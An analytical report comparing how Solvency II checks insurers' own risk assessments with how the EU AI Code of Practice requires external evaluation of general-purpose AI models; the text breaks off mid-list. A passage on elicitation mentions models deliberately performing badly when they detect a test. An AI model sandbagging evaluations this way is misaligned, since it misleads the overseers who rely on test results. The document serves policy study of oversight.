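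The motor insurer's directors could find the problem without being actuaries by asking how high claims inflation can go before the company breaks their limit. The answer, 3.9%, would alarm anyone who knew that the current rate was 5%. This question is a simple reverse stress test, which starts from a bad outcome and works back to what would cause it. EIOPA expects insurers to carry out such tests and to consider how sensitive their projections are to the assumptions. But it also lets each insurer decide which assumptions are reasonable for its capital projections, and no rule requires this one to test inflation at 5%. If the report contains a central projection of 160% and stress tests for a stock market fall and a hailstorm, the directors may see no reason to ask questions.

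The directors also have a reason not to question the 3% closely, because it comes from a business plan they approved. The actuaries' association told EIOPA that boards don't decide on business and risk strategies but approve what management suggests. EIOPA disagreed and kept the wording under which the board decides. This makes it harder for directors to blame management for a bad plan, but it also means they are reviewing their own decision when the plan's assumptions appear in the ORSA. Where executives sit on the board, some of the directors will have written the plan as well. A non-executive director who joined after the plan was agreed might be the director best placed to question it.

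### What happened to the "independent assessment"

The first European proposals were stricter about who should check the ORSA. In May 2008, CEIOPS published five principles, which Lavelle and colleagues reproduce. The last was that the ORSA should be properly documented "as well as independently assessed". CEIOPS wanted the board to ensure that the process was regularly assessed by people who had not been responsible for the part they reviewed. These could be internal or external auditors, or other skilled people inside or outside the company, and they would report their conclusions to the board.

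Under CEIOPS's proposal, a head of risk who had written the projections could not also have assessed them, but the insurer would not have had to commission an external review.

According to *ORSA and Independent Review* (2014), a post on an industry blog about Solvency II, a draft guideline from 2010 would have required an independent review of the ORSA every year. The requirement had gone by November 2011, when EIOPA opened its public consultation. The blogger says the industry had "lobbied out" the guideline. But EIOPA says in its 2012 report that it deleted the separate requirement so that nobody would think an additional review was necessary, since the ORSA would in any case fall under the regular independent review of the insurer's governance and the work of internal audit.

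Both explanations could be true. EIOPA held informal talks with selected stakeholders in the winter of 2010–2011, before the public consultation, and insurers had an interest in avoiding another annual review. The blogger, a contractor who would have profited from a review requirement, argues that none exists, which makes the blog's account of the rules more believable. But a blog post is weak evidence about why EIOPA changed its mind, and EIOPA's concern about duplication was not unreasonable. Deloitte, which could also expect to sell such reviews, agreed that a separate one was unnecessary, assuming that a risk management review would cover the ORSA at least once a year.

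That assumption did not become a rule. The blogger notes that the governance guidelines use the word "internal" for these reviews where EIOPA's 2012 answer used "independent", and wonders whether EIOPA had chosen the wrong word. Under the guidelines in force since 2016, the board decides how often the reviews take place and what they cover. A fixed interval and an explicit rule about who may not do the reviewing therefore disappeared between 2008 and 2012. Internal audit remains, and it is independent but can choose when to look at the ORSA. At an industry round table that the blogger cites, several participants from insurers preparing for Solvency II said that internal audit had reviewed their ORSA process, and they had dismissed the idea of hiring an outside firm.

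### What outside review the rules require

EU law requires a regular internal review of the insurer's governance, including the ORSA process, but not an external one. When the UK's Financial Reporting Council asked how competent the "third party" in the guidelines had to be, EIOPA replied that the guidelines were not meant to establish an external review. By "third party" it meant an internal or external auditor, or the supervisor. The supervisor's reading of the ORSA is the only outside check that every insurer can expect.

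Supervisors can demand outside work on a narrower subject. If they suspect that an insurer has misstated a material asset or liability and that its solvency may be at stake, EIOPA advises them to consider asking for a valuation or verification by an independent expert. The insurer must then be able to show that the expert is independent and competent, and hand over the expert's written opinion. These rules cover assets, such as an office building, and liabilities other than technical provisions, but not a forecast of claims inflation.

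National rules may add to this. Before Solvency II, some countries had a "responsible" or "appointed" actuary with legal duties, and EIOPA let their supervisors decide whether to keep the position and how to fit it in with the actuarial function.

Ireland's actuarial opinion on the ORSA must address the range of risks, the scenarios, whether the financial projections are appropriate, and whether the insurer is continuously complying with the rules on technical provisions. If the motor insurer were Irish, its head of actuarial function could not confirm that the provisions were sound without also addressing the 3%, because the opinion has to cover the projection built on it. The directors would also receive the opinion with the ORSA, rather than months later in a separate document.

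The Irish opinion is still an internal check, or at least a check by someone the insurer has chosen. The head of the actuarial function is reviewing their own work if they helped to prepare the projections. A signed professional opinion still has some value, because the actuary's reputation is at risk if the projections turn out to be unrealistic.

### Small insurers and outsourced functions

The discussion so far assumes that different people carry out the key functions, but the rules that apply until the end of January 2027 do not always require this. The Directive's recitals allow one person or unit in a smaller, less complex insurer to carry out several functions, except internal audit. The Delegated Regulation allows internal audit to be combined with other key functions too, if the arrangement suits the insurer's size and complexity, creates no conflict of interest, and avoids a cost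 that would be out of proportion to the insurer's total administrative expenses.

A captive insurer is a company that a business sets up to insure its own risks, often with a handful of staff. CEIOPS had suggested in a governance paper that people at such companies could hold several functions at once. In its *Comments on CEIOPS Issues Paper CEIOPS-IGSRR-24/08* (2009), the European Captive Insurance and Reinsurance Owners' Association objected that this would not work if each function also had to be objective and independent of operations. It added that a captive is too small to have its own internal audit function and normally relies on its parent company's audit department.

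If the same person heads the risk and actuarial functions, whoever writes the ORSA will know that claims inflation is running at 5%, because the information doesn't have to pass between departments. But if that person has persuaded themselves that 3% is the right assumption, no colleague has the same knowledge to challenge them, and a small insurer's board is less likely to include a director who can.

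An insurer can also outsource a key function, or the work of carrying out the ORSA. Under Article 49, it remains fully responsible for anything it outsources. It must notify the supervisor before outsourcing a key function. EIOPA also expects it to name someone in its own organisation who knows enough to challenge the provider's work. EIOPA does not treat outsourcing within a group as automatically needing less care.

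A consultant in this role stands in for an employee and does not provide an external review. But a consultant who works for ten motor insurers may well know that none of the others assumes 3%, which an employee would struggle to find out. If one firm supplies the actuarial function and also drafts the ORSA, it may be reviewing its own work. The safeguard is then the named person inside the insurer, but the insurer may have outsourced the work because nobody there could do it.

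### The changes due in January 2027

From 30 January 2027, Directive (EU) 2025/2, which amends Solvency II, will require most insurers to appoint different people to the four key functions. Insurers classed as "small and non-complex" may still combine risk management, compliance and actuarial work, or let the people responsible sit on the board, if they manage conflicts of interest. They may not combine any of these functions with internal audit. A medium-sized insurer that now has one person for risk and actuarial work will gain a second person who can check the work, although the head of risk may still write the ORSA.

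The amended Article 45 will also require insurers to analyse possible macroeconomic developments, including inflation, in the ORSA. Those with a material exposure to climate change must examine that exposure under long-term scenarios. The motor insurer could meet the inflation requirement with a forecast for consumer prices and still assume that car repair costs rise by 3%. Small and non-complex insurers will need to carry out an ORSA only every two years, unless their risks change significantly or the supervisor wants it more often. An optimistic assumption may therefore go unexamined for longer at the insurers with the fewest people to notice it.

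The most visible new outside check will be a mandatory external audit of the solvency balance sheet, which sets out an insurer's assets and liabilities as valued under Solvency II. Small and non-complex insurers and captives are exempt unless their member state decides otherwise. The balance sheet appears in the insurer's published solvency and financial condition report. The ORSA report is a separate document (Society of Actuaries in Ireland, 2016) that goes only to the supervisor, and the new audit does not cover it.

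The audit may help indirectly. If the motor insurer had also used 3% in its technical provisions, the auditor would probably compare that figure with recent claims and object, and the insurer could hardly correct the provisions without correcting the ORSA too. In the example, though, the provisions already use 5%, so the balance sheet would pass the audit and the error would remain in the ORSA projection, which the auditor has no duty to read.

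EIOPA is revising its guidelines at the same time, mainly by shortening them. In April 2026, it opened a consultation on 13 sets of guidelines, including those on the ORSA and governance, as part of a wider effort to cut administrative burdens (EIOPA, 2026). *EIOPA Consultation on the Shortening of Solvency II Guidelines* (Hadjistyllis, 2026) reports that EIOPA proposes deleting about 83 of 294 guidelines. EIOPA argues that these either repeat the revised law or describe what has become normal practice. The consultation closed in July, and the revised guidelines should take effect with the Directive.

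Insurers broadly welcome this, although their federation, Insurance Europe, distinguishes between removing duplication and deleting useful explanatory guidance. The Actuarial Association of Europe (2026), in its response to the *Public consultation on the proposal for shortening EIOPA Guidelines under Solvency II*, had no comments on the proposed changes to the ORSA guidelines, but it objected generally to deleting guidance on the grounds that a practice is "already well integrated". The practice may be well integrated because the guideline exists, and may fade once the guideline is gone and the staff who remember it have left.

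The association was talking about supervisors, but the same could happen at insurers. A board's duty to challenge the ORSA, and the record of what it changed, rest on guidelines and explanatory text, not on the wording of Article 45. If that text were cut back, a company with a strong head of risk and curious directors would carry on as before. At the motor insurer, where everybody has a plausible reason to accept 3%, someone may question the figure only because the text expects it.

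## What supervisors and insurer failures show about internal challenge

Insurers don't publish their ORSA reports, so outsiders can rarely tell whether a director or an actuary questioned an assumption such as the motor insurer's 3%. Supervisors, who read the reports, see more, as do investigators who have reconstructed what happened inside failed insurers.

### How a supervisor reads an ORSA

Article 36 of the Solvency II Directive, which Better Regulation reproduces, obliges supervisors to review every insurer's governance, including its ORSA, and to judge how well the insurer can assess its own risks. The later paragraphs, in EIOPA's online rulebook, let supervisors make an insurer correct any weaknesses they find. Each authority decides how often to carry out these reviews.

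The ORSA report is only one of the documents on the supervisor's desk. In its guidelines on supervisory review, EIOPA (2014) also lists the insurer's quantitative returns, its public solvency report, the authority's own warning indicators and earlier findings, and information from the market and the press. The review has three stages:

1. Risk assessment: the supervisor gives regular reports at least a high-level reading when they arrive. It places the insurer in one of four classes for the damage its failure would do and in one of four classes for the risks it faces. The classes help to determine how often and how closely the supervisor looks at the company.
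2. Detailed review: the supervisor studies the areas that look risky, either from its own office or by inspecting the insurer. It can ask for more data or have the insurer carry out further analysis.
3. Supervisory measures: the supervisor requires the insurer to put right what the review has found.

Suppose the motor insurer's supervisor reads that the solvency ratio will be 160% in three years. The company isn't large and its capital looks ample, so the supervisor puts it in a low risk class and plans little further work. The optimistic ORSA has then helped reduce the scrutiny that might have exposed it. But the quantitative returns also show recent claims costs. A supervisor who compares them with the ORSA can ask the insurer to repeat the projection with inflation at 5%, which gives a solvency ratio of 138%.

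Many of the questions supervisors ask are more general than this. In a talk on EIOPA's expectations, Zweimueller (2018) wanted supervisors to form a view on how an insurer turns its risk appetite into limits, whether it enforces them, and how quickly it can spot an emerging risk. EIOPA's *Supervisory Statement on ORSA in the context of COVID-19* also concentrated on the internal processes an insurer needs for a good ORSA. An insurer could do well on all of these questions and still use the wrong inflation rate. EIOPA's *Supervisory handbook* (2021) contains more detailed questionnaires. Much of the handbook is confidential, but EIOPA published the chapter on the review process in June 2026.

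The supervisor's reading is an outside check. Its staff gain nothing from a low risk estimate, and they read the ORSAs of competing motor insurers, so they can see whether only one company expects inflation to fall to 3%. But they work mainly with figures that the insurer has produced. In an independent re-test, someone outside the company would estimate inflation afresh from the claims records, project the claims and compare the result with the ORSA. A supervisor could do this during an inspection but doesn't have to, and an authority with many insurers to watch will probably reserve such work for companies that already look troubled. For AI models, by contrast, the Code expects outsiders to run their own tests.

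Supervisors should soon examine insurers' business plans more closely. EIOPA's *Revised Guidelines on supervisory review process* (2026) will replace the current ones on 30 January 2027, and EIOPA (2026) lists business model analysis among the additions. The draft, EIOPA's *Consultation Paper on the proposal for revised Guidelines on supervisory review process* (2025), proposed that supervisors carry out this analysis at least every three years. They would examine the assumptions in the insurer's business plan, look at economic conditions such as inflation, and compare the insurer's forecasts with those of its peers. One of EIOPA's examples is checking whether an insurer's expected cost savings are credible, which is the question the garage contracts raise. However, the motor insurer's whole projection covers only three years, so an analysis at that interval could come after the savings had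 failed to appear.

### What supervisors found in the first ORSAs

The broadest published review, EIOPA's *Supervisory Assessment of the Own Risk and Solvency Assessment* (2017), collected the experiences of 31 national authorities up to the end of 2016, the first year of Solvency II. It found that most insurers had made good progress in setting up the ORSA process and the vast majority had involved the heads of their key functions. Small insurers had more trouble with their ORSA policies and the quality of their data.

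EIOPA's findings on boards were worse. It wrote that board members "seem not to be fully involved" and therefore did not challenge crucial parts of the process, which affected the risk assessment and the stress tests. At most insurers, the board's strategic decisions did not reflect the ORSA's results. EIOPA concluded that this fell short of the legal requirements. Insurance Journal (2012) had reported EIOPA's expectations of boards more than four years earlier, so insurers had plenty of warning.

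EIOPA's other criticisms concern the content of the reports:

- Some insurers left out risks that are hard to quantify, and many did not connect the risk assessment with their business model.
- Some ORSA reports omitted the required comparison between the insurer's own risks and the assumptions of the standard formula.
- Some insurers relied too heavily on the formula to calculate what capital they needed.
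- Some group-wide ORSAs overlooked risks that were material to a local subsidiary.
- Stress tests needed to be better, including reverse stress tests.

Relying on the formula is a particularly damaging habit because it removes the reason for having an ORSA. If the managers in the flood-prone valley had copied the formula's figure, their board would have seen €50 million to spare instead of €20 million, and the report would have left out the risk of insuring a single valley. This could have happened without anyone being optimistic, because nobody did the extra work and nobody on the board asked for it.

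EIOPA was less specific about stress tests. It wanted scenarios that suit the insurer's risks, allow for several major events at once and make realistic assumptions about how management could respond. It did not publish examples of scenarios that were too mild, or say how common they were. In the rest of the assessment, it used words such as "majority" and "some" but did not state how many ORSAs the authorities had read or what share of them had each fault. The authorities were also judging reports from the first year of a new regime, so some of the faults may have been temporary.

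The assessment does not record whether internal audit or anyone else had independently reviewed the ORSAs. This seriously limits its use for judging internal challenge, because an internal auditor may have noticed a passive board long before the supervisor did, or may not have looked.

By the end of 2016, 23 of the 31 authorities had given feedback to individual insurers and 20 had commented publicly on the quality of the reports. Eighteen had done both and six had done neither, so insurers in those six countries had not yet heard what their supervisor thought of their reports.

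### What later reviews add

Supervisors have since paid more attention to written records of challenge. In the Central Bank of Ireland's *The Insurance Quarterly* (2021), the supervisor Stephen Marrey reported that some insurers attached a record to the ORSA report, showing the board's discussions and challenge, the actions taken and the actuary's opinion. Marrey found these records useful as proof that the ORSA was part of how the company managed its risks. In late 2025, after reviewing how life insurers prepare for disruptions to their operations, the bank also wanted board minutes to show robust discussion and challenge, according to the law firm William Fry's *Central Bank of Ireland Publishes Final Insurance Newsletter for 2025*.

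However, once supervisors reward such records, companies have a reason to produce them. A company secretary can write "the board challenged the inflation assumption" even if the exchange lasted only two minutes.

Genuine challenge can also have little effect. At some of the British insurers in the PRA's 2023 review, the risk function's doubts about optimistic plans seemed to have had little influence on the validation of the capital model.

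EIOPA had issued an opinion on using climate scenarios in the ORSA by 2021, when few insurers did so. According to its *Public statement on the monitoring exercise on the use of climate change* (2025), most of the insurers it examined now include them. They consider both physical risks, such as floods, and transition risks, such as losses on investments in fossil fuels. Insurers had been required to assess all material risks since 2016, so their own functions could have raised climate risk without being told to. Better data and growing public concern may explain part of the change, but the timing suggests that supervisors can get insurers to include a neglected risk in the ORSA by naming it. This is less helpful for an assumption specific to one company, like the 3%.

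### Failures and near misses

If internal challenge works, it ought to be weak or missing at insurers that get into trouble. EIOPA keeps a database of such cases, and its *Failures and near misses in insurance* (2018) covers 180 insurers from 31 countries between 1999 and 2016. Of these, 87 failed, 73 were near misses that recovered after the supervisor stepped in, and 20 were unresolved.

EIOPA asked national supervisors to name up to five causes for each case. The two most common were managers or staff who lacked the necessary skills, and inadequate governance and control. When EIOPA counted only the cause that supervisors considered the key problem, misjudged technical provisions ranked first for near misses and second for failures. Under-reserving, or setting aside too little money for claims, was the key problem in 27 cases (15%). An insurer's favourable estimate of its own liabilities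 is about as close as this evidence comes to optimism in an ORSA, but the database does not separate sincere optimism from motivated reasoning, deliberate understatement or poor data. EIOPA cites the Sharma report of 2002, an earlier study by European supervisors, which treated under-reserving as a result of deeper problems that often began with management.

Supervisors also reported the signs that had warned them of trouble or, in hindsight, could have. They could name any number of signs.

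| Warning sign | Life insurers (51 cases) | Non-life insurers (95 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Low or deteriorating capital | 35 | 74 |
| Evidence of poor management | 19 | 52 |
| Failure to do what the supervisor required or advised | 14 | 43 |
| Adverse report from auditors or actuaries, or poor response to one | 8 | 22 at most |

Adverse reports from auditors or actuaries are surprisingly rare, given that checking the figures is their job. The auditors or actuaries may have missed the problem, raised it in a meeting and let it drop, or written a critical report that the supervisor never saw. The category doesn't separate an insurer's own staff from outside firms, so it can't show which were more reliable. The third row suggests that outside checks can fail too, because in almost half the non-life cases the insurer had not done something the supervisor had told it to do.

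The database contains no healthy insurers, so these figures cannot show whether bad governance is more common among insurers that fail. Supervisors also chose which cases to report, at first only the five most economically significant in each country, and anyone explaining a collapse is likely to conclude that the management was poor. The near misses cannot show that supervisors are better than insiders at catching problems, because EIOPA counts a case as a near miss only if the insurer would not have survived without the supervisor's intervention. The database therefore leaves out cases where internal challenge succeeded, such as an actuary persuading the board to raise provisions in time.

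Most of the cases also predate Solvency II. EIOPA's *Failures and near misses in insurance* (2021), which extends the collection to 219 cases and to 2020, credits the new regime and mostly favourable markets with helping to prevent failures, but adds that "it is not a zero-failure regime". Policyholders lost something in 30% of the cases that reached resolution, when the authorities wind up or restructure an insurer that is no longer viable. Stronger internal governance and risk management were among the measures that supervisors most often required of struggling insurers, so supervisors evidently consider internal challenge worth repairing even at companies where it has just failed.

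### Equitable Life and HIH

Two well-documented collapses show in more detail how internal challenge can fail, though both happened well before Solvency II took effect, under different rules.

Equitable Life was a British mutual insurer, owned by its policyholders. It had sold pension policies that guaranteed a minimum rate for turning savings into an income for life, and these guarantees became expensive when interest rates fell in the 1990s. Equitable tried to limit the cost by paying smaller final bonuses to policyholders who used the guarantee. In July 2000 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that it could not do so, and in December the company closed to new business.

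British law required every life insurer to have an appointed actuary, who advised the board on the company's liabilities and on the bonuses it could afford. From 1991 to 1997, Equitable's appointed actuary, Roy Ranson, was also its chief executive. He therefore certified that the company could pay the generous bonuses he wanted to use to attract customers. The official inquiry, led by the Scottish judge Lord Penrose, reported in 2004 that the company had for years allotted policyholders more than its assets could support. The non-executive directors depended on Ranson for information and lacked the actuarial knowledge to question it.

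Separating the two jobs would have removed the conflict of interest, but it would not have given the directors the skill to understand a more independent actuary's advice or the will to act on it. Equitable's regulators did not make up for these weaknesses. Penrose mainly blamed the company, but also criticised the regulators, who had placed a good deal of trust in the appointed actuary. An outside check adds little if it relies on the insider it is meant to check for its view of the company.

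Outsiders had a larger role at HIH, which was one of Australia's biggest general insurers when it collapsed in March 2001. The liquidators put the shortfall at between A$3.6 billion and A$5.3 billion. The HIH Royal Commission, a public inquiry under the judge Neville Owen, concluded in 2003 that HIH failed mainly because it had not set aside enough for future claims. HIH had an outside consulting actuary, David Slee, and a leading firm of auditors, Arthur Andersen, but neither stopped this.

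How the work was divided helps to explain this. Slee provided a central estimate, which includes no margin in case claims turn out higher. Many insurers added their own margin, but HIH did not. Andersen relied on Slee's estimates when it audited the provisions, and the commission found that its audits lacked rigour. The board could point to the auditor's work, the auditor to the actuary's, and the actuary to the limits of what HIH had asked for. Three former Andersen partners also sat on HIH's board, one of them as chairman, which made it harder to regard the auditors as independent.

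HIH is the stronger warning against relying on outside review to correct a firm's optimism. It had two outside reviewers with professional reputations to lose, and it still ran out of money. Its failure shows that an outsider's opinion can be worth little when the firm decides what the outsider is asked. Equitable shows that internal challenge is worth little when one person holds the key positions. Neither case shows how often such arrangements work, because inquiries are held after failures.

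### Do stronger risk functions go with lower risk?

Finding out whether internal challenge makes a difference requires comparing many firms, including those that survived. The economists Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli did this for large US bank holding companies (companies that own banks) in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013). They built an index of how strong and independent each company's risk function was. It covered whether the company had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was a senior executive and among the best paid, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. It also included how experienced the board's risk committee was and how often it met.

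Companies that scored higher before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans and better results during it. They also had lower tail risk, which Ellul and Yerramilli measured by how far a company's shares fell on its worst trading days. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was associated with lower tail risk in the next.

The index is well chosen because it measures standing, not just whether a department exists. A risk officer who earns nearly as much as the chief executive is harder to ignore than the expert in Kahneman's curriculum team was. The result also fits EIOPA's 2017 finding that most insurers had the right functions in place but their boards made little use of the ORSA.

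The powerful risk officer may not be what reduced the risk, because a cautious board may both appoint such an officer and avoid dangerous loans. Ellul and Yerramilli used statistical methods to reduce this problem, but a study of this kind cannot remove it. They also studied American banks, whose losses show up in share prices every day, whereas many European insurers have no listed shares. Most importantly, they measured how much risk a bank took, not how accurately it described that risk, and a bank that takes little risk can still describe it too favourably.

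None of this work measures whether internal challenge makes ORSAs more accurate. EIOPA's assessment covers process and content, its database lists causes that supervisors named afterwards, and the American study concerns risk-taking. A direct test would compare the solvency ratios that insurers projected with their actual ratios three years later. A single insurer that forecast 160% and ended at 138% might have been unlucky, but an average shortfall across 200 insurers in ordinary years would suggest optimism. A smaller shortfall where someone other than the author had reviewed the projections, or where the board had demanded changes, would be evidence that internal challenge improves accuracy. Supervisors are best placed to run this test because they hold both the ORSA reports and the later results. EIOPA could not have done it in 2017, when the first three-year projections under Solvency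 II still had two years to run.

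## What the Code requires of external evaluators

Appendix 3.5 of the Code usually requires a Signatory to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test the model, in addition to its own testers, before it can finish its risk assessment. An insurer can finish its ORSA without anyone outside the company redoing any of the calculations.

The duty applies to each systemic risk separately. A Signatory may therefore need biologists to test whether a model helps people make weapons, and security specialists to test whether it can break into computers. These external tests are part of the full risk assessment, which a Signatory must complete, at a minimum, before it places the model on the market. During development, the Code requires only lighter tests at points the Signatory chooses, and these need not involve outsiders. External evaluators may therefore first see a model a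 few weeks before launch, when the Signatory's own staff have been using it for months.

### When a Signatory can do without outsiders

The Code exempts models that are "similarly safe or safer" than one the company already considers safe. It also exempts companies that cannot find a qualified evaluator.

To use the similar-model exemption, a Signatory compares the new model with a reference model, one risk at a time. The new model qualifies if:

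- the company foresees no materially different way in which the risk could arise;
- the model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error, on relevant lightweight benchmarks (quick standard tests);
- the company knows of no difference in design, capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that is likely to increase the risk materially, and has no other good reason to think the risk has grown.

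The company may disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk. The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 or have gone through the full assessment, with a Model Report delivered to the AI Office. The company must also know the reference model well and have no reason to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

This exemption makes sense for a smaller, cheaper version of a model that outsiders have already tested. It will rarely cover a new flagship, which normally outscores its predecessor. Its weakness is that the company makes the comparison itself, using quick tests that may miss some of what the new model can do, and the Code asks for a wide safety margin to allow for this. A company might also release several versions without an outside test if each is only slightly more capable than the last and then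 serves as the reference for the next. When a reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

A company that relies on the failed-search exemption must have started looking for evaluators early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and must have promptly notified any it identified. It must also count the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, but the Code does not specify how much more cautious the company must be. A company whose dangerous tier starts at 40 solved hacking tasks might lower its limit to 30, or it might acknowledge the uncertainty in a paragraph and keep the limit at 40. Small and medium-sized companies can ask the AI Office for help meeting the rule.

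### Qualifications and working conditions

Evaluators must be independent of the company and have expertise in the particular risk, experience of testing models, and adequate information security. They must also agree to protect any trade secrets their work gives them access to. Under the Code, signs of expertise include having a relevant doctorate or equivalent experience, developing a recognised evaluation method, and working in the field for three years. The AI Office is developing a way to score evaluators on qualification and independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

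The Code sets the same standard of working conditions for outside evaluators as for the company's own testing teams:

| Condition | What the Code asks for | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Access | As appropriate, the model's internal calculations, its raw outputs and written reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards | A model that refuses to plan an attack may still be able to |
| Information | As appropriate, the model's specification and system prompt (its standing instructions), relevant training data, test sets and earlier results | Evaluators can check whether the model met the test answers in training |
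| Time | Enough to design, debug, run and analyse the tests; at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods | A rushed test tends to make a model look weak |
| Other resources | Computing power for long and repeated runs, enough staff, and engineering support | A software fault or a refusal can look like inability |

The Code gives 20 business days as an example, not a fixed minimum. That may be plenty for evaluators who bring a test they have used before, but too little for those who must build one. Evaluators would also struggle to match a determined attacker in that time. In its rules on protecting models from theft, the Code describes a typical non-state threat as about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation.

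The Code also sets a standard for elicitation, the work of bringing out what a model can do. Internal and external evaluators must use at least state-of-the-art methods, which reduce the risk of under-elicitation and of the model deliberately performing badly because it has detected a test. Their elicitation must at least match what relevant attackers could achieve. But the Signatory writes the scenarios that determine which attackers are relevant. If it considers only a lone amateur, evaluators can meet this part of the standard with a fairly undemanding test.

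A Signatory may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of an outside test without the evaluators' express permission. Otherwise it could train its next model on the questions, or adjust its safeguards to block those questions and few others, and the same test would give a reassuring result the following year. But the Signatory also needs the evaluators' consent to check their work in detail, so if it suspects that a software fault inflated the score, it has to ask them for the records.

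### Outside testing after release

Once a model is on the market, Measure 3.5 requires the Signatory to give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to its most capable released version, to that version's written reasoning and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. The Signatory must also publish its criteria for choosing among applicants. Researchers who would not have won a contract to test the model before launch can therefore apply to test it afterwards, although the Signatory still selects them. The similar-model exemption applies here too.

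The Signatory may use external evaluators' results only to assess and reduce systemic risk, and may not train its models on the test material without permission. It must not retaliate against evaluators for testing or publishing their findings, whether through the courts or by technical means such as closing their accounts. To keep this protection, evaluators must not intentionally disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the Signatory's published procedure for disclosing weaknesses.

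Under that procedure, the company can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days from the day it learns of the findings. It can delay longer in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk. This exception is reasonable, but it could cover many cybersecurity findings, because attackers could learn what to try from a convincing account of how evaluators got a model to attack a network.

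The Code's ban on retaliation and its limit on publication delays apply to evaluators who test a model after release. Appendix 3.5 contains neither, so evaluators who test before release depend mainly on their contracts. A separate measure gives, as one example of a healthy risk culture, a company not retaliating against people who have worked for it and take concerns about systemic risk to the authorities. That could help a contracted evaluator, but it is only an example and does not cover publication. Evaluators who test before release therefore have weaker written protection, even though they have the best chance of influencing the release.

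### What the AI Office learns about the evaluators

The Model Report must explain why the Signatory chose its evaluators, with reference to the qualification criteria, and describe the access and resources they received. The Signatory can instead arrange for the evaluators to describe their access and resources directly to the AI Office. This option is useful because evaluators who had only five days and a heavily restricted version of the model would probably describe those conditions more critically than the Signatory would.

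A Signatory does not have to endorse the evaluators' own reports when it includes them. A Signatory that used no outside evaluator must justify the exemption it relied on. For the similar-model exemption, it must show how both the new model and the reference model meet the criteria.

A company that uses the 15 extra business days for its full report must still explain in its interim report whether and how the evaluators' input informed the decision. It can submit the detailed test results and the evaluators' own reports up to three weeks after the model has gone on sale.

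### What stays with the company

An evaluation shows what a model did under certain conditions. To get from there to a decision, the Signatory has to take several more steps, and the Code leaves all of them to the company:

1. Risk modelling: it works out how the capability could lead to harm, for example how a criminal group might use the model to shut down a hospital.
2. Risk estimation: it judges how likely and how severe that harm would be.
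3. Safety margin: it decides how much room to leave for flawed tests, later improvements in the model and safeguards that fail.
4. Acceptance determination: it applies its own criteria and decides whether to go ahead.

Outside evaluators may have opinions on any of these, but the Code doesn't require anyone to ask for those opinions, and it doesn't require the evaluators to approve the conclusion. A Signatory therefore can't easily shift responsibility to its reviewers the way HIH's board could. But a reader who learns that outsiders evaluated a model may wrongly assume they agreed it was safe.

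*Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a report by the AI policy research institute GovAI, finds that developers have considerable discretion over how they evaluate and report biological risks. Companies use different methods, baselines and formats, so their results are difficult to compare. The AI Office therefore can't check one Model Report against others as easily as an insurance supervisor can with ORSAs.

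In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that safety testing involves choices about what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, and that nobody compels developers to disclose these as choices. The criticism is partly right. The Code requires Signatories to justify their acceptance criteria to the AI Office and to keep records of key risk assessment decisions, which the AI Office can ask to see. But it doesn't require them to list the options they rejected or to publish any of this. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them.

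### Who checks inside the company

Since the company keeps these decisions, its internal controls still matter. Commitment 8 divides them into four responsibilities (ownership, support and monitoring, assurance, and oversight), which broadly match the three lines and the board. The executives who own the risks also manage the response to serious incidents. The executive responsible for support and monitoring helps and monitors them, and conducts risk assessments. The head of assurance, with outside help as appropriate, reports to the oversight body on whether the whole arrangement is adequate.

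The executive who does the monitoring is in much the same position as the insurer's head of risk. Both are free of responsibility for sales, and both may have to criticise an assessment that they or their staff produced. The assurance role comes closer to a fresh look, but it concerns whether processes and measures are adequate, and an auditor could fulfil it without rerunning any tests. The Code requires less of small and medium-sized companies, where one board member may carry out the oversight and the board itself may provide the assurance by periodically assessing the company's processes.

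The Code also calls for these people to have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power matters because a monitoring team without it cannot repeat an evaluation it distrusts. The Code's measure on risk culture comes closest to addressing optimism bias inside the company. It requires Signatories to take appropriate steps so that the people responsible take "a reasoned and balanced approach" to systemic risk. Examples of signs of success include staff who can challenge decisions, incentives that encourage unbiased assessment, and anonymous surveys in which employees say they are comfortable raising concerns, but a company can choose others.

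In a report of 28 October 2026, the European Commission set out how to interpret these rules, considering their wording, context and purpose, and the principles that obligations should be proportionate and have practical effect. The report ends with priorities for implementing each measure and a detailed checklist for dividing up responsibilities. A checklist can show whether anyone at a company holds the assurance role, but it is less useful for finding out whether that person has ever disagreed with anyone.

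### An example: the hacking test

In the invented Model Report described earlier, a model solves 20 of 100 hacking tasks with one attempt per task, and the company's dangerous tier for cyber offence starts at 40 solved. Suppose outside evaluators test the model before release with ten attempts per task, and it solves 45.

Both results can be correct. Suppose that the model always solves 8 of the tasks, has a 32% chance per attempt on another 38, and can never solve the remaining 54:

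one attempt: 8 + 38 × 0.32 ≈ 20

ten attempts: 8 + 38 × (1 − 0.68¹⁰) ≈ 45

The internal test arguably fell short of the Code's standard, since letting the model try again is an easy and well-known way to bring out more of its abilities.

The company must include the 45 in its Model Report, which has to cover all relevant results and describe how each test brought out the model's abilities. It will need the evaluators' permission to supply the random samples from the outside test. It must also explain what part their result played in its decision.

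What happens next depends on the company, which has three main options:

1. Accept the result and add safeguards. The model has reached the tier, so the company puts in place the protections it has planned for that tier, such as blocking dangerous requests or limiting access to vetted customers. If the risk was unacceptable without them, it must assess the risk again before release. If this was its highest tier, it also has to define a higher one.
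2. Dispute the result. The company may argue that the tasks are easier than real attacks, or that its tier assumed a single attempt. It can then find the risk acceptable and release the model, provided that it gives its reasons.
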